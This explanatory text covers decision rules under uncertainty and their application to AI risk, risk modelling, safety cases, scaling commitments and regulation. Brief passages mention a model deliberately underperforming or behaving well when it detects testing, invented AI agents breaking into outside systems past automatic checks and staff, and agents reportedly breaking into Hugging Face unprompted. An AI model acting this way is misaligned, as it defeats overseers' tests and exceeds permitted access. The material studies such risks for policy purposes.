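In these economic models, people have probabilities, even if they disagree about them. Some people defend maximin for cases in which nobody has probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, gives the example of choosing between A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

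The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines four objections to this argument in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). One is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they give up almost nothing to do so. Real precautions usually require them to give up things they care about. In Sunstein's view, removing the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

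Sunstein rejects two other objections. Some economists say that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, since it would make people refuse a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. He replies that this example includes probabilities, while the rule is meant for cases without them. Others, including Milton Friedman, argue that no such cases exist because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

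Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that regulators rarely lack probabilities completely. They can usually give at least a range for either the probability or the benefits, and this may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it even if they can't narrow that range. He still thinks some real problems are exceptions, and he doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%.

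Even then, people can compare the sizes of the possible gains and losses. Suppose allowing a new technology would gain society $2 billion a year at best and lose it $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, which Sunstein thinks makes little sense if society can easily afford the loss. A country that followed maximin for every possible catastrophe might also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely. He recommends the rule mainly when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the threat of catastrophe is genuine and it would be unwise to wait and learn.

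This advice is harder to apply to advanced AI than to most technologies, because the possible gains and losses are both enormous. Caution can also have a catastrophic worst case, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped stop. If people count extinction as the worst case of both building AI and not building it, maximin gives them no reason to prefer either.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with candidate policies rather than probabilities. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert.

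The study used a computer model of how people choose energy technologies to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for efficient technology, and both together. The analysts set plausible ranges for the model's inputs. Some inputs were well known, such as the preindustrial amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but others were not, such as how much energy prices slow economic growth. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the whole range.

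Next, the analysts identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, and varied them to see how much regret each policy produced. Using both measures could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. The analysts also mapped how probable certain conditions had to be for each policy to do best. The last step is to search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, and revise the policy or the futures if necessary. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood planners who think of new wall arrangements after seeing how the first ones perform.

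AI policy is a harder case because there is no accepted model of how AI will affect society. Most of the experts' disagreement about AI and jobs was over this point, so analysts would need several rival models as well as ranges for the inputs. But a small version of the method works on the release example. The table shows the regret from three policies in five futures.

| Future | Release now | Wait, then release unless research finds a flaw | Wait, then release only if research shows there is none |
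|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, research works, no early catch | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| p = 0.3, research works, no early catch | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0.3, research fails, no early catch | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| p = 0.3, research works, company catches harm early | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| p = 0.01, research fails, no early catch | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The third row shows a weakness in the middle policy. If research reveals nothing, the company releases a dangerous system anyway, with only one period of gains to weigh against the risk. The stricter policy in the last column prevents this, but it can keep a probably safe system off the market for good, as the fifth row shows.

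No policy is best in all five futures, so the company has to decide how much regret it will accept. If the limit is 9.5, the strict policy stays within it in four futures and each of the others in three. If the limit is 18, releasing now stays within it in all five futures and each of the others in four.

### How philosophers assess it

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends the idea behind this method, which it calls robust satisficing. People decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances, rather than the one with the best expected outcome.

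Mogensen and Thorstad see the appeal of maximin-style rules, since a policy that is best under somebody's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. But they think these rules give too much weight to the extremes by ignoring a policy's results under moderate assumptions. In the release example, only the two ends of the range affected the choice.

But Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method brings back the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Saying that a policy passes in four out of five futures is much like treating the futures as equally likely and giving the policy an 80% chance of passing. If analysts split one future into ten slightly different versions, that future would count ten times as much. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer.

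They also ask why people should settle for a "good enough" policy instead of choosing the most robust one. They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In this comparison, each future is a voter that approves every policy with an acceptable result in that future. They suggest that robust satisficing may share some of the advantages claimed for approval voting.

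There is not yet enough experience with the method to tell whether it leads to better long-term decisions. Lempert and his colleagues have said that this question needs empirical testing, but they developed the method only around 2000, and the policies it is meant for take decades to show their effects. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that for now the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on how reasonable it seems.

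### Which futures count as plausible

Each rule replaces some missing knowledge with a judgement.

| Rule | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | One probability and one value for every outcome |
| Maximin | Which bad outcomes are realistic enough to count |
| Minimax regret | Which outcomes count, how large the gains and losses are, and which options to compare |
| Robust decision-making | Which models and ranges to use, how to count the futures, and what is good enough |

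None of the rules avoids probability completely, because anyone using them has to leave some futures out. Gardiner would apply maximin only to credible threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made a judgement about its probability.

For AI, this judgement can determine the choice. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while Geoffrey Irving could narrow his estimate only to between 10% and 90%. Suppose the company in the release example used these percentages for p, and again had to choose between releasing now and never releasing. With the experts' range, release is worth at least 8, so even a company that follows maximin would release the system. With Irving's range, release could be worth as little as −70, and even a company that follows minimax regret would never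 release it.

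## Risk assessment when the probabilities are not settled

The company in the release example had to put a figure on p, the chance that its system was flawed, and its decision could depend on that figure. Engineers usually estimate the probability of a serious accident by splitting the accident into steps, estimating each step from whatever records they have, and combining the results. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on nuclear reactors, in 1975, and engineers have since used the method in aerospace and chemical plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines what it would take to apply it to AI.

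### Event trees and fault trees

An assessment starts with a hazard, a source of possible harm such as a tank of reactive chemicals. An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose the pump that cools the tank stops once every five years on average. A backup pump fails to start 1% of the time, and when that happens, the operators are too slow to shut the plant down 10% of the time.

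| After the pump stops | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The backup starts | 0.2 × 0.99 | 0.198 |
| The backup fails, but the operators shut the plant down | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| The backup fails, the operators are too slow and the tank explodes | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |

Engineers can estimate that the tank will explode about once in 5,000 years, even if nobody has seen an explosion, because pumps fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

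A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The backup pump fails if it is stuck or if it has no power, and it has no power only if both the grid and the generator are down. If the grid is down 2% of the time and the generator fails 5% of the time, the pump lacks power 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time. If the pump is stuck 0.9% of the time, it fails about 1% of the time in total, which is the figure in the event tree.

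AI lacks most of these inputs. Companies have few records of serious failures, and they replace each model before they can collect many more. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, whereas a pump can fail in only a few. A trained network also has no separate part that keeps it honest and that engineers could test alone, as they could test a valve. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, conclude that uncertainty about AI is largely epistemic, and they expect it to last as long as companies build AI by today's methods. They also blame companies for withholding information, such as model weights, from outside researchers.

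### When every branch has a range

An analyst can still draw an event tree for AI, but has to give each branch a range of probabilities. Here is an invented example for AI agents at a large company.

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets a task it cannot finish within the rules | 1,000 times a year | 100 to 10,000 |
| It tries to break into an outside system | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
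| An automatic check misses the attempt | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| Staff fail to stop it in time | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives one break-in every ten years. The result falls to one every 9,000 years if every step is at the bottom of its range, and rises to 90 a year if every step is at the top.

All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The first two estimates could be off by a factor of 10 either way and the last two by a factor of 3. The logarithms of these factors are 1 and 0.48, and they combine as

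√(1² + 1² + 0.48² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.57

The total could therefore be off by a factor of 10^1.57, or about 37. This gives a 90% range from one break-in every 370 years to nearly four a year. For more complicated trees, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

The average over the range is about 1.1 break-ins a year, eleven times the best estimate of one a decade, because high values raise the average far more than low values reduce it. A company that planned for the best estimate would be badly underprepared on average.

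The steps may also be linked. If attempts that fool the automatic check then fool the staff half the time rather than 10% of the time, the best estimate rises to one break-in every two years. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk assume the steps are independent, although a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked.

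### Scenarios with estimates

Touzet and colleagues want developers to write out each path from hazard to harm and then estimate how likely and how damaging it is. They complain that AI companies mostly measure capabilities, which are only one input to this calculation. A score on a hacking test does not measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their victims defend themselves.

Touzet and colleagues also want analysts to show how much of a risk comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Suppose ten experts all give a 10% chance of disaster, while in another group of ten, one is certain of disaster and nine are certain of safety. The average is 10% in both groups, but only in the second could finding out who is right change the figure a lot. They therefore recommend publishing a family of curves that spans the experts' disagreement instead of a single averaged curve.

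Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. For the worst outcomes, all five require firm guarantees based on the design as well as estimates of probability. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI, but say that it will take research into systems whose safety people can prove.

### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, following the steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They give full inputs for one of the nine. In this scenario, gangs of about ten people exploit software flaws to get into companies with 75 to 250 employees, then steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. The yearly loss is the number of gangs, times the attacks each one makes, times the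 chance of success, times the loss per successful attack. These are some of the inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
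| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

With the most likely values, and with five easier steps included, each attack has a 6.4% chance of success and the total loss is about $102 million a year. Multiplying all the low values gives about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high values gives about $16 billion.

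Even a simple input such as "10 gangs" depends on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. They could partly check the result. If everyone in the trade earned as much as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with one estimate of $813 million for 2024.

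Next, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and revise them. Since this was slow and expensive, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' answers gave the following yearly losses:

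| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| One that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Test results narrowed these ranges very little. Analysts can use a benchmark score to decide which row applies, but the most likely loss differs between rows by only a factor of two. The range within each row spans a factor of about 100 or 200. Most of the inputs stayed as uncertain as before. For example, the chance of getting in ranged from 25% to 90% without AI and from 18% to 93% with the best AI of October 2025.

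The losses in the table may also be too low. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Unlike the simulated experts, they also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

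### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot deal with entirely new kinds of attack. Carpenter and colleagues designed a procedure for harms that nobody has described yet:

1. A team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has never happened, including its causes and what might prevent or limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
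3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures.
4. The writers and underwriters start again, each using what the other produced in the last round.

The calculation comes from insurance. If N events happen in a given period and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their costs, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected annual loss is the expected number of events per year times their average cost. Suppose one kind of AI accident has already happened and recurs about once every ten years, at a cost of $1 billion. Someone who looks only at the past will expect to lose $100 million a year. If a research team then describes a second kind, which underwriters expect once a century at a cost of $20 billion, the expected loss rises to $300 million a year.

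Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it likely, even though every added detail makes that exact story less probable. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the procedure to calm some fears, since underwriters will give implausible stories low probabilities.

The second step is the weak point. Underwriters have no claims records for events that have never happened, so they have to rely on judgement, as the forecasters of extinction did. The total also leaves out any catastrophe the team has not imagined.

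### What the workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their report compares two families of methods. In the scenario-based family, which includes the ransomware model, analysts follow an attack step by step and estimate the loss. In the other family, they draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with the probability of each effect given each combination of its causes. The network can include the defenders' countermeasures, and analysts use it to calculate the probability that a threat exceeds a level of harm chosen in advance.

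Bayesian networks can represent links between steps, but they require many estimates. An effect with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond to an attack.

Both families leave out many possible harms, so workshop participants thought that many of today's estimates may in effect be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between two safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe. The estimates are also hard to check because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps, for example by measuring how much AI improves novice hackers' performance on a challenge. They also suggest building several models on different assumptions. If the same safety measure ranks first in all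 of them, a government can choose it with some confidence, even if the models give different estimates of the loss.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It need not produce a number. A developer might claim that a customer service model cannot help anyone break into a computer, and support this with narrower claims that the model lacks the skill, that it has no internet access, and that testers tried hard to bring out any hidden ability. The developer then has to look for "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail, such as the model recognising the tests and deliberately doing badly.

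Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases in their policies. Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case. If a case needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the whole case has only an 81% chance of holding. For the whole case to have a 99% chance, each claim would need a 99.75% chance.

Touzet and colleagues think developers should not use safety cases as a substitute for risk models. A developer writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to conclude that the system is safe, and may never search for all the paths to harm. The paper cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that this encourages confirmation bias and would rather developers try to show that their system is unsafe. The warning is fair, but risk models can also leave out important paths. Several of Touzet's co-authors, including Murray and Papadatos,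 also worked on the ransomware model, so the preference for risk models comes from people who build them. A developer can use both by including the risk model as evidence in the safety case.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories that provide the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on what the state of the art is.

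This also lets companies state uncertainty in very different ways. One company might publish a full range of losses with the assumptions behind it, while another rates the same risk "moderate", and both could say they had used the best available method. Jackson and colleagues recommend giving developers incentives to disclose their assumptions and evidence, which would help outsiders find out why two assessments differ.

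### False precision

Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how harmful the outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose official use of extinction estimates for much the same reason. Some workshop participants worried more narrowly that a more detailed model can look more accurate while depending more on weak assumptions.

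In two of the cyberattack study's nine scenarios, for example, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent drop came from unjustified confidence. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original inputs had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

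Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when everyone writes "high risk". Ranges can also show which test to run next. In the invented tree for AI agents, if tests could measure the rate of attempted break-ins to within a factor of two, the uncertainty in the total would fall from a factor of 37 either way to about 18. Measuring the automatic check's miss rate perfectly would reduce it only to 31, so the company should test the agents first.

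The cyberattack models gave less guidance because all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Two of these, the number of attackers and how often they attack, depend largely on people, so police records might narrow the range as much as another test of the AI would. Even so, an official can learn this from a model with explicit ranges but not from a single figure or a verbal rating.

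The reply is strong for familiar kinds of attack, but ranges don't reflect the risk from a scenario that is missing from the model. The study was about misuse, and in all nine of its scenarios human attackers use AI as a tool. Seven months after the study appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

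## Regulating before the evidence is in

Even when a risk assessment gives only a wide range of possible losses, officials have to decide whether to make rules now or wait for a better estimate. AI policy proposals differ largely in how much their supporters expect people to learn about AI, and how soon.

### Two dilemmas

Officials deciding whether to regulate AI before the evidence is in face the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary but a delay may prove too long. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned that if governments wait, a sudden leap in capability could make a risk impossible to reduce. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026) adds that early measures can also do harm.

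They also explain why the evidence comes late. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. Companies have reasons to keep what they know private. The evidence on harms such as AI-generated fakes is solid, but for risks from future systems people have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Technical change can also make a rule outdated. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them, but developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

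David Collingridge described an older form of the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. People could see the dust, so they could deal with it. Nobody could have justified restricting cars to prevent the congestion and pollution that came decades later, and by then people had built their towns around cars.

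Collingridge had in mind dependence that builds up slowly and makes change difficult but seldom impossible. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, for example. Late action on AI could fail completely, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Dependence on AI is also growing. A few models already support services in healthcare, finance and education, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American power, water and other critical systems are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them against the risks.

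Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma, advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes would show quickly and be easy and inexpensive to fix. Like trial and error, this is a good approach to AI when failures appear early and people survive them.

### Resilience

One response is to prepare society for harm from any source. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends making it the central goal of AI policy. The best-known advocates of resilience are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and rejects the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving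 quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The best argument for resilience is that much of it is worth paying for whatever AI turns out to do. Suppose backups cost a hospital $2 million a year and reduce its loss in a ransomware attack from $50 million to $10 million. Because they save $40 million per attack, they are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5% a year. If the chance of an attack by ordinary criminals is already 6%, the hospital should buy them without waiting to find out how much AI will add to the risk.

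The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but objects that it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply from the website that Narayanan and Kapoor write for, concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can misuse a model without first reorganising a company. But it argues that rivals and openly available models catch up with the best systems within months. If restrictions can provide only a few months' delay, governments need to strengthen their defences anyway.

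Resilience is a good answer to cyberattacks and other misuse, where people can usually repair the damage. It does not answer the fear of an AI system that nobody can stop, because such a system might leave nobody to recover. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad range of other defences, including work on alignment, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote.

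Resilience depends less on testing than any other response does, since a hospital can install backups without knowing what the next model will do. However, it relies on the first serious harms being small enough to survive and learn from. It also requires a government to decide what it is protecting, and from what. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected the views of more than 50 experts, who could not agree on what the term meant. Some took it to mean restoring files that an AI agent had deleted, and others producing records for regulators.

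### Conditional commitments

Companies and governments can also agree now on what they will do if a test or forecast crosses a threshold. For example, a developer might promise to add stronger security and monitor how people use a model if that model can give novices real help in making biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks call for development to stop at the highest level of risk.

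These commitments let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who thinks a danger will never arrive can agree to a demanding safeguard against it, because they expect never to have to implement it. In 2025, the commitments also led several developers to strengthen their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

The threshold has to leave enough time to respond. If a capability doubles every T months, and safeguards take L months to prepare, the trigger has to be at

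dangerous level / 2^(L/T)

Suppose safeguards take ten months to prepare and a capability doubles every five. The capability will grow fourfold during that time, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If progress then speeds up and the capability doubles every two and a half months, the same trigger gives five months' notice instead of ten. A test can show that a model has reached the trigger, but estimating how much time is left requires a forecast.

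Anthropic's experience shows both the use of these commitments and their main weakness. The company published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

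In February 2026, Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version calls for a risk report every three to six months and lets senior executives and the board veto major advances in capability. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

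One threshold in the policy is a dramatic speed-up of AI progress by AI itself, whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. After METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, METR's Ajeya Cotra said the company seemed to have crossed this threshold already (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The same day, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising to report where the company stood against its policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

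Accepting a forecast as a trigger lets a company act before measurements settle the question. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error, so if a company had promised to act once its progress doubled, and would accept only measurements as proof, its staff could have argued about the figure for months. But outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can check a test score, and a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could simply forecast that it would stay below it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met, though since February it has had no commitment to pause on its own when that happens.

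Critics object that a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies' frameworks have no standard outside audit. A developer that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

Supporters can reply that this is a reason to write the conditions into law. If every competitor has to stop at the same threshold, none loses its place in the market by stopping. A law would also prevent companies from changing the terms at will. But like any conditional commitment, it would still rely on tests or forecasts to reveal a dangerous ability before anyone can use it, and early enough to prepare. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well, the safeguards may never come into force.

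### A pause

Geoffrey Irving doubts that the basic disputes about AI will be settled in time, and he wants people to pause AI development now rather than wait for a threshold. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives, and he doesn't want those disputes to take over urgent discussions about what to do.

The case for a pause is that people can end one that proves unnecessary, though they will have lost some of AI's benefits in the meantime, but they cannot undo an extinction. Economic models of delay also favour waiting when a harm is irreversible and people will learn something while they wait. Researchers could keep learning during a pause by studying existing AI models.

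Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown was a milder form of precaution. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Another mild form is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the regulation.

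*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the main objection to strong precautions: they restrict people because of harms that have not happened, they burden companies for what criminals might do with their products, and governments often impose them by emergency order instead of ordinary lawmaking. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even this was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and its basic methods are widely known. Governments would therefore have to keep extending their controls, perhaps to openly available models and then to research. The essay argues that supporters of such measures should say where they would stop.

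Supporters of a pause can answer that this argument is mainly about stopping existing abilities from spreading. A pause is meant to stop companies from training stronger models, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A government can find a building full of chips much more easily than a copied file.

But this answer weakens over time, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years. A government would have to keep lowering its limit, much as the essay predicts. A pause is therefore easier to defend as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent solution.

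A pause also needs a condition for ending. Irving assumes that today's tests cannot answer the most important questions in time. If he is right, a pause is useful only if researchers can answer them during the extra years, for example by showing that models stay honest when their supervisors know less than they do. If they cannot, supporters will have to choose between ending the pause without an answer and making it permanent, as Nate Soares would prefer.

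### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also make rules to find out more. California's SB 53, a state law, requires AI companies to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice calls for evaluations and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to tell whether such rules reduce harm.

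Collecting incident reports from many companies can reveal failures too rare for any one company to recognise as a pattern. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, and ten companies each carry out 50,000 runs. Each company would see half an incident on average, and has only a 9% chance of seeing two or more. A regulator who collects all the reports would see five on average, and has a 96% chance of seeing at least two. This requires no extra tests, but each company has to notice its incidents and report them honestly.

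People who want these rules still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it goes further. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI policy on scientific evidence and also use policy to produce it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

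Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential, but warn that requiring too much of it leads governments to neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before, and AI companies hold much of the data. Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and list 15 ways to do so, including registers of models, independent assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

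The two groups would support many of the same laws. They differ more over how governments should act while evidence is lacking. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policies without a sound basis, while Casper and colleagues worry more about governments treating missing evidence as a reason not to act. The tobacco example only partly supports Casper and colleagues. When the industry was asking for more proof in 1965, scientists had already largely established, on strong evidence, that smoking causes cancer. Nobody has evidence that strong about loss of control of AI. But the example does show why governments should not let companies decide when there is enough evidence.

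The main objection to relying on these rules is that people can have evidence and still do nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI researchers from around the world, accepts that a lack of science may not be the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Its contributors worry that some kinds of incident will continue even though companies could prevent them with existing methods.

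Supporters can reply that every other response needs this information. A government cannot set a sensible threshold, or decide when to end a pause, if only the companies know what their models do. METR could measure the speed-up at Anthropic only because the company opened its records. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. A law could meet both concerns by requiring companies to give the full report to a regulator in confidence.

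Rules of this kind depend on companies already having much of the evidence people need, or being able to collect it easily, and on that evidence arriving before any irreversible harm. They are least useful against failures that come without warning.

### Early rules that can change

A government may have to regulate before any of this evidence is complete, then correct its rules later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for this in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Their argument treats AI as a complex system, one with so many interacting parts that it is hard to predict how the whole will behave. A small fault can spread through such a system, as when a power cut brings down the internet, which causes further power cuts.

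Kolt and colleagues conclude that the argument for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the action may no longer work. Their example is closing borders during a pandemic. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and doubles every three days, and a health service can trace the contacts of 500 cases. The service can keep up only for the first week, when it knows least about the disease. By day 15 there will be 3,200 cases.

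They also want rules that change as people learn. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its AI risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but officials can update some parts without a new law. Kolt and colleagues note that none of the major frameworks they compared specifies what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because the people writing the rules can't anticipate everything.

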